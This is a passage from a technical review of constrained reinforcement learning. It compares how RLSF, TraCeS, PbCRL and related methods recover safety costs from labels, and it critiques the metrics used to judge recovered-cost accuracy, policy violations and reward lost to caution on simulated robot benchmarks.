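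Ranking ignores the size of the costs, however. If a model assigned a cost of 0.02 to every unsafe step and 0.01 to every safe step, the order would be perfect and the estimated cost of the safe policy would be 10.2. Multiplying all the costs by ten would leave the order unchanged but raise the total to 102, so the policy would now exceed a fixed budget of 25 that it had met before.

### Matching the true cost or matching the labels

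Chirra and colleagues plotted RLSF's recovered cost alongside the true cost for the Point robot on the Goal and Circle tasks. On Goal, the two costs agreed closely once the method had enough data. On Circle, the recovered cost was slightly too high. They conclude that the recovered costs correlate strongly with the true ones.

The Goal result barely tests blame assignment, because each label there covers a single state. Circle is a harder test, because one label covers 500 steps. The slight overestimate there is consistent with the proof that RLSF can only overestimate, in which case there are no misses ($M=0$) and the whole gap consists of false alarms. But the proof's conditions do not strictly hold for a neural network, and a slightly high total could also come from many misses and slightly more false alarms. Reporting recall separately would distinguish the two cases.

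Chirra and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy, but against the label that each step inherits from its episode. They trained the network for 250,000 steps with whole-episode labels, tested its predictions on the next 50,000 steps, and averaged the results over three runs. The network was less accurate on episodes with many novel states. This supports their decision to focus labelling on such episodes, but it does not measure how well the network recovers the true cost.

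A perfect copy of the true cost would score poorly on this test. If a 500-step Circle episode has 40 unsafe steps, the episode is labeled "unsafe" and all 500 steps inherit that label. The true cost matches the inherited label on only the 40 unsafe steps, which gives an accuracy of 8%. A model that flags every step would score 100% on this episode. In a test set with equal numbers of such episodes and entirely safe ones, the true cost would score 54%.

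A state can also inherit both safe and unsafe labels, which limits how accurate any model can be. If a state has 30 safe labels and 70 unsafe ones, the best prediction is right only 70% of the time. Low accuracy on these labels can therefore mean that the network is poor or that safe and unsafe episodes share many states.

Low and colleagues also report label accuracy, but for whole trajectories instead of steps. Before policy training began, the TraCeS network correctly predicted between 89% and 97% of the labels on unseen trajectories, depending on the task. They give this range for reference only, because the network keeps learning while the policy trains.

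They also plotted the predicted probability of no violation against the true total cost on Ant, Walker2d, BallRun and CarRun. In the last two tasks, a ball or a car has to run down an avenue without crossing the boundaries on either side. The predicted probability was high for trajectories within the budget of 25, dropped quickly above it, and varied most near the budget. This is good evidence that the network is accurate on whole trajectories, but weak evidence that it is accurate on single steps, since a model like C, which gets the totals right but flags the wrong steps, could produce the same plot.

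### Two ratios for locating blame

To check individual steps, Low and colleagues compute two ratios for a trajectory. Both divide by the trajectory's average recovered cost, so the scale of the recovered cost cancels out. With $\hat c_t$ for the recovered cost, $c_t$ for the true cost and $t^*$ for the step at which the true total first passes the budget, they are

$$R_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\text{mean of }\hat c_t\text{ over steps with }c_t=0}{\text{mean of }\hat c_t\text{ over all steps}},\qquad R_{\text{cross}}(k)=\frac{\text{mean of }\hat c_t\text{ over a 5-step window at }t^*+k}{\text{mean of }\hat c_t\text{ over all steps}}.$$

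The safe-step ratio $R_{\text{safe}}$ should be low, and the crossing ratio $R_{\text{cross}}$ should be high when the offset $k$ is close to zero. Low and colleagues report that TraCeS assigns little cost to safe steps and that the crossing ratio rises above 1 around the violation. They describe the values near the crossing as mostly well above 1 for BallRun, CarRun and Ant.

The safe-step ratio is closely related to precision. If a share $q$ of the trajectory's recovered cost falls on safe steps, and a share $u$ of the steps is unsafe, then

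$$R_{\text{safe}}=\frac{q}{1-u}.$$

For a recovered cost of 0 or 1, $q$ is one minus the precision. On the safe policy, model B has a ratio of $0.6/0.98\approx 0.61$, even though 30 of its 50 flags are wrong. Flagging steps at random gives a ratio of 1 on average, so any value below 1 is better than chance. But because so few steps are unsafe, a ratio well below 1 can still leave much of the recovered cost on safe steps. At a ratio of 0.5, that share would be 49%. The formula also ignores recall, so a model that flagged one of the 20 unsafe steps and nothing else would have a perfect ratio of 0.

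The crossing ratio measures something other than per-state accuracy, and the exact true cost does not get the best score on it. Suppose the robot on Circle is outside the walls from steps 101 to 110 and from 301 to 330, as in the earlier example. Its total cost passes 25 at step 316. The table compares four recovered costs for this episode, using the window from step 314 to 318.

| Recovered cost | Recall | Safe-step ratio | Crossing ratio at offset 0 |
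|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the true cost | 100% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 from step 301 to 330, 0 elsewhere | 75% | 0 | 16.7 |
| 1 at step 316, 0 elsewhere | 2.5% | 0 | 100 |
| 1 at every step | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The exact copy has an average cost of 0.08 per step and a cost of 1 throughout the window, so its crossing ratio is 12.5. A network that misses the earlier excursion scores higher, and one that misses all but one of the unsafe steps scores eight times as high. A high crossing ratio therefore shows that the network has found the moment when the verdict changes, which is what the checkpoint labels record, but it does not measure how many of the unsafe steps the network has found.

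The target crossing ratio also depends on the trajectory. An unconstrained HalfCheetah exceeds the speed limit on about 933 of 1,000 steps. If all five steps in the window are unsafe, an exact copy of the true cost has a crossing ratio of $1/0.933\approx 1.07$, which looks poor compared with the 12.5 on Circle. Reporting the true cost's crossing ratio for each trajectory would help. A recovered cost with a much higher ratio would be too concentrated, and one with a much lower ratio would be too spread out.

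The labels on Ant and Walker2d are 20 steps apart, but those on BallRun and CarRun are only five steps apart, the same length as the window. During training, the labels on BallRun and CarRun already locate the crossing almost as finely as the ratio can measure it, so the result on Ant is more impressive. Trajectories that stay within budget have no crossing, so the ratio does not measure whether the network assigns cost to the right steps in a mild violation.

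### Overlap and squared error

Researchers who infer constraints from expert demonstrations have used more direct measures. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports a constraint mean squared error, the average of $(\hat c-c)^2$ over an evenly spaced grid. Its versions of Ant and HalfCheetah restrict the robot's position instead of its speed. The robot must keep its coordinate $z$ at −1 or above, and the grid runs from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. The paper's method had errors of 0.07 on Ant and 0.05 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.41 and 0.35 for an earlier method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

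Of the 101 grid points, 40 are unsafe, so a model that flags nothing has an error of about 0.40. ICRL did no better than that on Ant. For a cost of 0 or 1, an error of 0.05 means about five wrong grid points, or a wall half a unit out of place. But squared error depends on the scale of the cost. A method that can output costs above 1 might recover a cost of 2 on every unsafe step. With twice the budget, that cost would permit exactly the same policies as the true cost, but its error would be about 0.40, the same as for flagging nothing.

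Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, measure overlap instead. Their index, the intersection over union, is the number of states that are both flagged and unsafe, divided by the number that are either:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{H}{H+M+F}.$$

The formula leaves out safe states that were not flagged, so the score is not inflated when violations are rare. On the safe policy with 20 unsafe steps, A and C score 0 and B scores 0.4. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) uses the same index for robots that reach around obstacles. Both studies also report the trained policy's violation rate per step.

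Peng and Billard argue that a policy's performance is a poor guide to the quality of a recovered constraint, because it depends heavily on the algorithm that trains the policy. They re-ran the published ICRL code on HalfCheetah and compared ICRL with a simple classifier. The two had about the same overlap with the true constraint, but the classifier's policy earned less reward. The classifier gave an intermediate cost to states that both the expert and the policy visited. Because the budget was zero, these costs kept raising the multiplier $\lambda$, and the policy became too cautious. When they changed the classifier's cut-off so that only states it judged clearly unsafe had a cost, $\lambda$ levelled off and the reward rose to match ICRL's.

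The paper concludes that the difference came from policy training and not from the constraint. This is only partly convincing, because the two recovered costs did differ. One was near zero on the shared states and the other was not. Overlap did not show this because it records only which side of a cut-off each state is on. Squared error on the same states would have shown it.

Li and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that most studies judge cost models by prediction accuracy alone and do not check how the models affect the policy. This is not true of RLSF and TraCeS, whose main results are the rewards and costs of trained policies. Their evidence about individual steps is limited to a few plots.

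### Which states to score

All of these measures depend on which states the researcher includes. Suppose the true walls on Circle are at 0.7 and a method places them at 0.6. The recovered cost is then wrong only in the states between the recovered and true walls. If the trained policy stays within the recovered walls, its own episodes include none of those states, so measuring on them gives an accuracy of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero despite the error.

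If the method places the walls at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the policy can gain reward by using the space between 0.7 and 0.8, and those steps appear in its episodes as missed violations. The final policy's states are therefore a good sample for finding missed violations but a poor one for finding false alarms.

States from the true-cost baseline are better for finding false alarms. That policy earns reward by using the space up to 0.7, so it visits the strip between 0.6 and 0.7 where the false alarms are. Its states also give more weight to the false alarms that matter, since wrongly flagging a corner does no harm if no good policy would enter it. Reporting the false-alarm rate on these episodes and recall on the other set would cover both kinds of error.

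Accuracy on the training data is less informative because it mainly shows how well the method fits data it has already seen. Early episodes on Circle go far beyond the walls, where even a badly placed estimate of the wall gives the right answer, which raises the score. RLSF also selects episodes for labelling by their novelty, so its labelled data do not reflect how often any one policy visits a state.

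Accuracy on a uniform sample depends on the area that the researcher samples, though not on any policy. With recovered walls at 0.6 and positions drawn evenly from −1.4 to 1.4, the accuracy is 93% and the overlap is 0.88. Doubling the width of the range raises the accuracy to 96% and the overlap to 0.95, although neither wall has moved. Peng and Billard make the related point that direct comparisons treat all unsafe states equally, even though states near the boundary should generally matter more.

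Uniform sampling is also practical only when a state consists of a few numbers. The Point robot's state on Circle includes 16 lidar values and its motion readings, and most random combinations of these could never occur. Uniform sampling is impossible for TraCeS, because its costs depend on the episode so far.

### Do the observations determine the true cost?

The cost network takes only the robot's observations as input, and these may not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. For example, with only the lidar readings for the circle and no compass, a robot 0.8 to the side of the centre could have the same readings as a robot 0.8 in front of the centre, although only the first is outside the walls.

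If ten steps share the same reading and two of them are unsafe, a model has to treat all ten alike, however many labels it is trained on. It makes the fewest errors, two, by leaving them all unflagged and missing both violations. Flagging all ten would catch both violations but raise eight false alarms.

The choice of inputs varies even within one study. To test whether one robot's recovered cost could train another, Chirra and colleagues removed the information about the robot itself, such as its acceleration and velocity, and kept the lidar readings related to the task. This lets the cost transfer to a robot with a different body, but the same choice would fail for a rule about speed. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Gaurav and colleagues gave their constraint network only the coordinate $z$, which determines whether a state is safe. The network did not have to learn which of the robot's many readings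 mattered, so its low errors are not comparable with those of a network that receives every reading.

Training the constraint network directly on the true constraint can separate these causes. Gaurav and colleagues did this, without demonstrations, to find the lowest error the network could reach. The network used in their experiments reached an error of 0.00 in all six environments with a known constraint, while a smaller one with a single hidden layer had an error of 0.09 in one of them. The inputs and the chosen network were therefore good enough, and the remaining error of 0.05 on HalfCheetah came from learning the constraint through demonstrations.

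RLSF on Goal is close to such a control, because a label for every state is the true cost in another form. The close match there suggests that the robot's sensors largely determine the cost on that task. On Circle, a researcher could train the same network once with a label for every step and once with a label for every episode, then score both on the same states. The difference between the scores would be the error from assigning an episode's blame to individual steps.

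## How safe are policies trained on recovered costs?

A policy can avoid ever crossing a real wall even if the recovered cost it was trained on places that wall slightly wrong, so researchers also test the policy itself. They train it on the recovered cost, freeze it, and run it for a set number of new episodes. They score these episodes using only the true cost, which the simulator computes at every step.

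Freezing the policy matters because costs logged during training come from a policy that is still changing and adds random variation to its actions to explore. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also used scores from an image-recognition model. On a task where a car must reach a goal among puddles, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 43.0 at the end of training, and the other version had 25.6. The gap shrank to 34.2 versus 32.3 when they froze the same policies and removed the random variation.

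### Three ways to count violations

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ episodes of $T$ steps each, where a step costs 0 or 1. If $C_i$ is the total true cost of episode $i$ and $d$ is the budget, the three usual measures are

$$\text{unsafe steps}=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_i C_i,\qquad \text{mean cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i,\qquad \text{episodes over budget}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[C_i>d].$$

Papers use "violation rate" for both the share of unsafe steps and the share of episodes over budget. The share of unsafe steps is the mean cost per episode divided by the episode length. The share of episodes over budget can't be calculated from either of those numbers. The table shows three invented policies, each with ten 500-step episodes and a budget of 25.

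| Costs of the ten episodes | Unsafe steps | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cost 26, four cost 21 | 4.8% | 24 | 60% |
| Nine cost 0, one costs 240 | 4.8% | 24 | 10% |
| Nine cost 2, one costs 282 | 6.0% | 30 | 10% |

The first policy meets the budget on average but exceeds it in most episodes. An even larger share of episodes could exceed the budget with a mean of 24, since 12 of every 13 could cost 26 if the thirteenth cost nothing. The third policy exceeds the budget on average, although nine of its ten episodes are almost free of violations.

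A real policy's mean cost doesn't show how often its episodes exceed the limit. In a driving simulator, one of Tetteh and Fleming's PPO-Lagrangian runs had a mean cost of 17.0, but 8% of its episodes exceeded the limit of 25 and 6% exceeded 100. On the puddle task, all 12 runs had means above 25, but about four-fifths of their episodes stayed within the limit.

The choice of measure can also change which policy looks safer. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), Wagner, Kanwar and Ong trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero and recorded how many episodes had no violations. On the harder Circle task with a car, the mean cost was 22, but 86% of episodes were free of violations, so the remaining 14% must have averaged about 157. On Hopper, the mean cost was only 2.9, but just 58% of episodes were free of violations.

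Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive budget suits harms such as wear or battery use, where a small amount is acceptable, but not collisions. Safety-Gymnasium's budgets nevertheless apply to the expected total cost, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The first policy in the table therefore satisfies the benchmark, although a labeller applying the budget of 25 to each episode would reject six of its ten episodes.

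### RLSF's results on eleven tasks

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, with six training runs per task. They report the share of unsafe steps for the seven tasks with a budget of zero, and the mean cost for the four Goal and Push tasks.

Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with two methods that use safety labels without recovering a cost for each step. Self-imitation safe reinforcement learning (SIM) sorts episodes into good and bad by both reward and safety, then trains the policy to resemble the good ones and differ from the bad ones. Safe distribution matching (SDM), which they designed for the comparison, sorts episodes by safety alone and keeps the reward as a separate objective. Both methods received a label for every training episode, roughly ten times as many labels as RLSF received.

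| Task (budget) | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost, best run | RLSF, mean | SIM, mean | SDM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle (0) | 0.40% | 1.90% | 35.21% | 11.43% |
| Car Circle (0) | 0.84% | 0.54% | 4.53% | 6.20% |
| Blocked Swimmer (0) | 3.91% | 0.01% | 13.33% | 92.80% |
| HalfCheetah (0) | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 59.40% |
| Hopper (0) | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Walker2d (0) | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 1.58% |
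| Point Goal (40) | 34.19 | 35.08 | 52.76 | 30.57 |
| Car Goal (40) | 41.67 | 41.25 | 33.33 | 34.71 |
| Point Push (35) | 26.08 | 30.51 | 45.43 | 22.89 |
| Car Push (35) | 20.53 | 27.69 | 36.55 | 23.25 |

In Blocked Swimmer, a swimming robot must not pass a certain point. In Biased Pendulum, the eleventh task, a cart must not drift too far left. SIM broke that second rule on 49% of steps and SDM on 40%, and Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF did better than both.

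RLSF's violation rates are low on all six zero-budget tasks in the table, but none is zero. In a 500-step episode, its 1.9% rate on Point Circle amounts to 9.5 unsafe steps, and its 0.54% rate on Car Circle amounts to 2.7. Chirra and colleagues treat all rates below 1% as equally safe, which allows up to ten unsafe steps per episode on a 1,000-step task. That seems reasonable for brief speeding but lenient for collisions.

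In theory, RLSF's recovered cost can only overestimate the true cost. If that held in Point Circle, the final policy's recovered cost was at least 9.5 per episode, so PPO-Lagrangian had failed to bring it down to the budget of zero. Otherwise, the network missed some unsafe steps. Reporting the final policy's recovered cost next to its true cost would show which of these happened.

SDM had a lower mean cost than RLSF on every Goal and Push task and stayed within every budget. Judged by violations alone, it was the safer method on these tasks, though its policies earned very little reward. RLSF's mean cost on Car Goal was 41.25, slightly over the budget of 40. The standard error is 2.27, so six runs are too few to tell whether RLSF's long-run mean is above or below the budget.

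The true-cost column gives the best run, while the other columns give means. Chirra and colleagues did this to have an upper bound to match. If "best" means safest, this makes the comparison stricter for RLSF. With six runs whose results are normally distributed, the expected best is about 1.27 standard deviations better than the mean, so a recovered cost that worked as well as the true one would still appear worse. But a run can also count as best because of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian's best run on Car Goal was over budget. A single run also doesn't show how often training on the true cost fails.

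Chirra and colleagues tested transfer by training Doggo, a four-legged robot, with the cost recovered from the Point robot, and compared its mean results with those from training on the true cost. On Circle, Doggo's violation rate was 0.18% with the transferred cost and 0.63% with the true cost. On Goal, with a budget of 40, its mean cost was 37.31 after training on the transferred cost and 40.86 after training on the true cost, a difference well within the error of three runs.

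RLSF was also trained in three driving scenarios: a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The cost penalised speeding, leaving the road, driving backwards and coming too close to other cars. RLSF had a violation rate similar to PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and far below plain PPO.

### TraCeS with a hidden budget

Low and colleagues used 12 tasks, each with a true budget of 25. They trained eight policies per task and method, ran each policy for 100 evaluation episodes, and reported the mean cost. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the eight policies. RLSF's published code did not support the last four tasks.

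| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | RLSF | Cost-Threshold | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 21.5 (7.2) | 1.6 (2.2) | 25.3 (15.9) | 16.2 (7.2) |
| Point Circle, level 2 | 29.1 (6.0) | 2.6 (4.5) | 22.7 (13.5) | 19.8 (9.5) |
| Car Circle, level 1 | 23.5 (5.9) | 33.8 (41.7) | 28.2 (11.7) | 11.3 (8.0) |
| Car Circle, level 2 | 28.3 (5.2) | 20.2 (17.0) | 44.0 (24.0) | 11.9 (10.0) |
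| Ant | 14.4 (6.8) | 5.8 (2.6) | 20.3 (4.1) | 19.5 (5.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 2.1 (1.2) | 0.5 (0.9) | 99.7 (74.5) | 22.4 (5.3) |
| Hopper | 29.1 (36.2) | 20.4 (44.2) | 284.2 (289.2) | 17.1 (4.7) |
| Walker2d | 10.3 (5.5) | 0.3 (0.3) | 16.7 (9.1) | 24.1 (3.9) |
| AntRun | 25.4 (25.3) | – | 33.3 (21.5) | 21.4 (1.9) |
| BallRun | 17.8 (28.9) | – | 35.3 (22.3) | 24.7 (0.8) |
| CarRun | 22.0 (8.9) | – | 13.3 (11.9) | 23.3 (1.1) |
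| DroneRun | 33.2 (8.1) | – | 18.1 (7.2) | 13.6 (10.5) |

TraCeS's mean cost is within the budget on all 12 tasks. RLSF's mean cost is within the budget on seven of the eight tasks it was tested on. The Cost-Threshold baseline's is within the budget on three of those eight tasks and two of the other four. TraCeS did better than RLSF even though only RLSF was given the budget, but RLSF used checkpoint labels, which its design does not assume.

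Counting passes and failures hides how much the costs differ. Cost-Threshold fails on level 1 of Point Circle with a cost of 25.3 and on Hopper with 284.2, and each counts as one failure. TraCeS passes on BallRun with 24.7, only 0.6 below Cost-Threshold's cost on Point Circle.

A method could also pass by being cautious regardless of the budget. To test whether TraCeS responds to the hidden budget, Low and colleagues changed the budget to 50 on four tasks and produced new labels to match. TraCeS's mean cost rose to 38.9 on Ant, 47.9 on Hopper, 43.9 on AntRun and 49.9 on CarRun. This is good evidence that the policies were using the information in the labels, because the costs of a method that was simply cautious would not be expected to rise.

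### Is the true-cost baseline a ceiling?

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget on five of the 12 tasks, even though it was given both the true cost and the budget. On those five tasks, the policies trained on TraCeS's recovered cost had a lower true cost than PPO-Lagrangian, although Low and colleagues use the term reference ceilings for methods given the true cost.

Noise is part of the explanation. With eight runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 2.8. Five means exceed 25, but only DroneRun's does so by more than two standard errors, and AntRun's 25.4 is indistinguishable from 25.

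The two methods also have different targets. On a task where breaking the rule earns more reward, PPO-Lagrangian can earn more by using the whole budget, so its mean cost should end up close to 25, with small errors putting it on either side. TraCeS aims for at least 90% acceptable episodes, and its approximation makes the requirement stricter still. Low and colleagues varied the required percentage on Ant, Hopper, AntRun and CarRun, using 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. At 90%, all four mean costs were between 16 and 23. At 50%, they were 27.3, 49.1, 30.5 and 41.0, all over budget and all higher than PPO-Lagrangian's in the main experiment. The safety advantage of TraCeS therefore depends heavily on its stricter target.

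The training algorithm matters too. Low and colleagues ran four others with the true cost. CPPO-PID, which also uses the cost's rate of change to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$, exceeded the budget on one task, TRPO-Saute on three, FOCOPS on five and CUP on six. Training on the true cost would therefore appear to work nearly always if CPPO-PID were used as the ceiling, but only half the time if CUP were.

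True cost alone isn't a useful benchmark, because a robot can get a cost of 0 by staying in the middle of the Circle arena. Training on the true cost gives an upper limit on the reward that a policy can earn at a given level of safety, but only if the optimisation is perfect. To see how close a TraCeS policy with a true cost of 16.2 comes to this limit, a researcher could train PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost with a budget near 16 and compare the two policies' rewards. Training at several budgets would allow the same comparison for every method.

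### What "non-violating" means across training runs

Low and colleagues call a method non-violating on a task if its mean cost over the eight policies is within the budget of 25. On Walker2d, TraCeS has a mean of 24.1 and a standard deviation of 3.9, so the mean is less than a quarter of a standard deviation below the budget. If the costs are normally distributed, about 41% of policies, or roughly three of the eight, would exceed the budget. The same calculation gives 35% on BallRun and 31% on HalfCheetah. Someone deploying TraCeS would use only one policy, which could easily violate the constraint.

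Over eight runs, TraCeS's mean cost is more than two standard errors below the budget of 25 on eight of the 12 tasks. On the other four (Walker2d, BallRun, HalfCheetah and the second level of Point Circle), these runs aren't enough to tell whether the long-run average is within the budget.

A mean cost over the budget can be just as misleading. RLSF's costs on Car Circle have a mean of 33.8 and a standard deviation of 41.7, which could come from seven policies with a cost of 19 and one with a cost of 137. A method that usually works but sometimes fails badly needs a different fix from one that is always slightly over budget. Listing the cost of each policy, as Tetteh and Fleming do, would distinguish the two cases.

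Their study also shows how much the results can change when the same experiment is repeated. In the hardest driving setting, they trained one configuration in two separate sets of runs. Episode cost exceeded 100 in 19.4% of episodes in the first set and 27.6% in the second. For individual policies, this share ranged from 0% to 48%. Tetteh and Fleming therefore base their error estimates on the number of training runs, not episodes. Running one policy for thousands of episodes measures that policy very precisely but does little to predict how the next policy trained with the same method will perform.

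Evaluating a policy over more episodes makes rare failures easier to detect. If a policy goes badly wrong in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that 100 evaluation episodes will contain no such failure.

TraCeS's main results also omit the share of acceptable episodes, which is the quantity its training controls. A mean cost of 24.1 could come from 90% of episodes costing 22 and 10% costing 43, which would meet the 90% target. It could equally come from a majority of episodes costing 26, which would miss it. Low and colleagues had the true cost of every evaluation episode, so they could easily have reported this share.

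### RCI on a highway and with a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues trained policies for their highway and robot-arm tasks with an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and uses a Lagrange multiplier for the cost. They compared RCI with three alternatives that used the same algorithm: the Hazard classifier; Sparse, which uses the original stop label as the cost; and Reward-Only, which ignores safety.

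They report that RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two environments. RCI had fewer violations than both Sparse and Hazard, so spreading the cost over earlier steps helped, even though in theory it doesn't change the best policy. An episode's cost here records only whether a stop occurred, so the violation rate is closest to the share of episodes with any violation. It isn't comparable with RLSF's share of unsafe steps or TraCeS's mean cost.

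The way the researchers chose the policies complicates the result. For each method, they trained three policies at each of five budgets, ranging from the 10th to the 50th percentile of the episode costs in the data. They then evaluated the policy with the fewest violations over 1,000 episodes, using the true safety rule.

This procedure favours methods whose policies vary more. Suppose two methods have the same average violation rate of 10%, but the standard deviation across policies is 1 percentage point for the first and 4 for the second. The best of 15 independent policies is expected to be about 1.74 standard deviations below the average, so the expected reported rate would be 8.3% for the first method and 3.1% for the second. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes the part of this gap due to luck in the evaluation, but not the part due to real differences between policies.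 Reward-Only has no budget to vary, so its best policy is chosen from only three. With the same average and a standard deviation of 4 points, its reported rate would be about 6.6%, which makes every method with a budget look better by comparison.

The procedure also tends to pick cautious policies. At the 10th-percentile budget, one RCI policy stayed far from other cars and then left the highway, while at the 30th percentile it kept driving forward. With the arm, the strictest budget made the robot prioritize avoiding the hazard over reaching its target. Choosing a policy by its true violation count also uses information that would be unavailable without a known cost function.

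None of this favours RCI over Sparse or Hazard unless RCI's policies vary more or respond more strongly to the budget. Gelo and colleagues also ran a highway test with the budget and selection rule fixed across methods, and RCI still had fewer violations with all three kinds of recorded data. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though it may have enlarged it. Publishing the violation rate at every budget would show how much selection contributed.

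### Violations during training

A policy's final score leaves out everything that happened while it was learning. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures this by evaluating the policy repeatedly during training and adding up the cost above the budget. If $\hat C(t)$ is the mean episode cost after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the measure is

$$V=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\hat C(t)-d\big)\,dt .$$

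With a budget of 25, a policy whose cost is 100 for the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards would score 0.75. A policy whose cost is 20 throughout would score 0, but the two would look equally safe in the final evaluation.

Training can involve many unsafe steps. Low and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on Circle, or 20,000 episodes. If the first 1,000 episodes had a mean cost of 202.5, which Ji and colleagues measured for plain PPO, they would contain about 200,000 unsafe steps. The 100 evaluation episodes of a TraCeS policy with a mean cost of 16.2 contain 1,620 unsafe steps.

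Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS is meant to satisfy the constraint eventually and that early training can be unsafe. Recovering the cost adds to the difficulty because the constraint is unreliable until the network has been trained on enough labels, some of which have to come from unsafe episodes. A network trained only on safe laps of the circle gets no information about where the walls are. Low and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the network on previously recorded episodes, but someone still has to collect those.

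RCI avoids new violations during training because the policy doesn't act until training ends. However, its data came from policies that Gelo and colleagues had trained to ignore safety, including drivers that collided often.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every policy the agent runs during learning to have an expected cost within the budget. Wagner and colleagues set aside safety during training by assuming that it takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm. That assumption is fair for a robot trained in simulation before deployment, but harder to defend when the labels come from people watching a real machine, because the unsafe episodes they label really happened.

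## How much reward is lost to excess caution?

A policy can avoid nearly all violations by doing very little. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, SIM had a violation rate of 0.0% on Hopper and Walker2d, but its policies earned total rewards of only 990 and 993. Both tasks give a reward of about 1 per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about the same.

### Two measures of conservatism

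Two measures follow from the averages that papers already publish. Let $J_r$ and $J_c$ be a policy's average total reward and true cost, $J_r^*$ the reward of the true-cost baseline, and $d$ the budget. Then

$$\text{reward share}=\frac{J_r}{J_r^*},\qquad \text{unused budget}=\frac{d-J_c}{d}.$$

If the baseline earns a reward of 20 and a policy earns 15, the policy's reward share is 75%. If the policy also has a cost of 5 under a budget of 20, it leaves 75% of the budget unused. The unused share is negative when a policy exceeds the budget and undefined when the budget is zero.

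Neither measure isolates conservatism, since a policy can earn little because its training failed. The reward share also depends on how much reward the task gives for doing nothing. On Hopper, RLSF earned 1,409 and the baseline's best run earned 1,705, a share of 83%. Standing still earns 1,000, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share to 58%.

### PbCRL's results on six tasks

Li and colleagues compared three methods with the true-cost baseline on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. One method, PPO-BT, learns its cost with the plain Bradley-Terry model, without PbCRL's dead zone. Each cell below gives the reward share, then the unused budget.

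| Task (budget) | Baseline reward | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 | 90%, 7% | 80%, 35% | 95%, −12% |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 | 87%, 8% | 79%, 27% | 92%, 2% |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 | 89%, 3% | 82%, 19% | 101%, −18% |
| Goal (20) | 23.50 | 100%, 8% | 25%, 59% | 103%, −35% |
| Push (35) | 4.77 | 67%, 0% | 22%, 43% | 86%, −20% |
| Button (40) | 8.96 | 97%, 6% | −22%, 89% | 101%, −27% |

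RLSF was the most cautious method on every task. On Goal it earned 5.78 and used only 8.2 of its budget of 20. It did far better on that task in its designers' tests, which used a label for every state. On Button it earned −2.01. The robot earns reward there by getting closer to its target, so a negative total means it moved away from its targets on balance.

PPO-BT earned more reward than PbCRL on all six tasks, but it exceeded the cost budget on five of them, including Goal, where its cost was 26.97 against a limit of 20. Chirra and colleagues report a more extreme case on Blocked Swimmer, where SDM earned almost four times as much reward as the baseline's best run because it spent 93% of its steps past the forbidden point.

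Walker2d is the exception for PPO-BT, which stayed within the budget there and earned a reward of 2,807, compared with 2,659 for PbCRL. The difference is about the size of the reported spread between runs, but it is not evidence that the dead zone helped on this task.

PbCRL's result on Push looks different from RLSF's. It used 34.86 of the budget of 35, so by that measure it was not cautious, yet it earned only two-thirds of the baseline's reward. Its recovered cost may contain both false alarms, which would keep the robot out of useful safe places, and missed violations, which would let it incur cost elsewhere. The effects of these errors on the total cost would offset each other. Alternatively, the policy may not have learned to push the box well. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

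Another experiment on Goal shows that a low reward share doesn't always mean a policy is too cautious. When Li and colleagues gave the variance term in PbCRL's loss ten times its usual weight, the policy earned 6.5, nearly as little as RLSF's overly safe policy, but its true cost of 21.9 was over budget. Removing the term cut the reward from 23.4 to 20.7 but barely changed the true cost, which went from 18.5 to 18.4. The form of a recovered cost can therefore affect reward even when the policy ends up equally safe.

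### What a larger budget is worth

The reward lost by leaving budget unused depends on the task. Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with a budget of 20 for every task, which gives a second data point for the baseline on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Original budget | Baseline reward | Baseline reward with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
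| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Quadrupling the budget on Walker2d raised the reward by less than 1%. Halving it on Button removed 71% of the reward.

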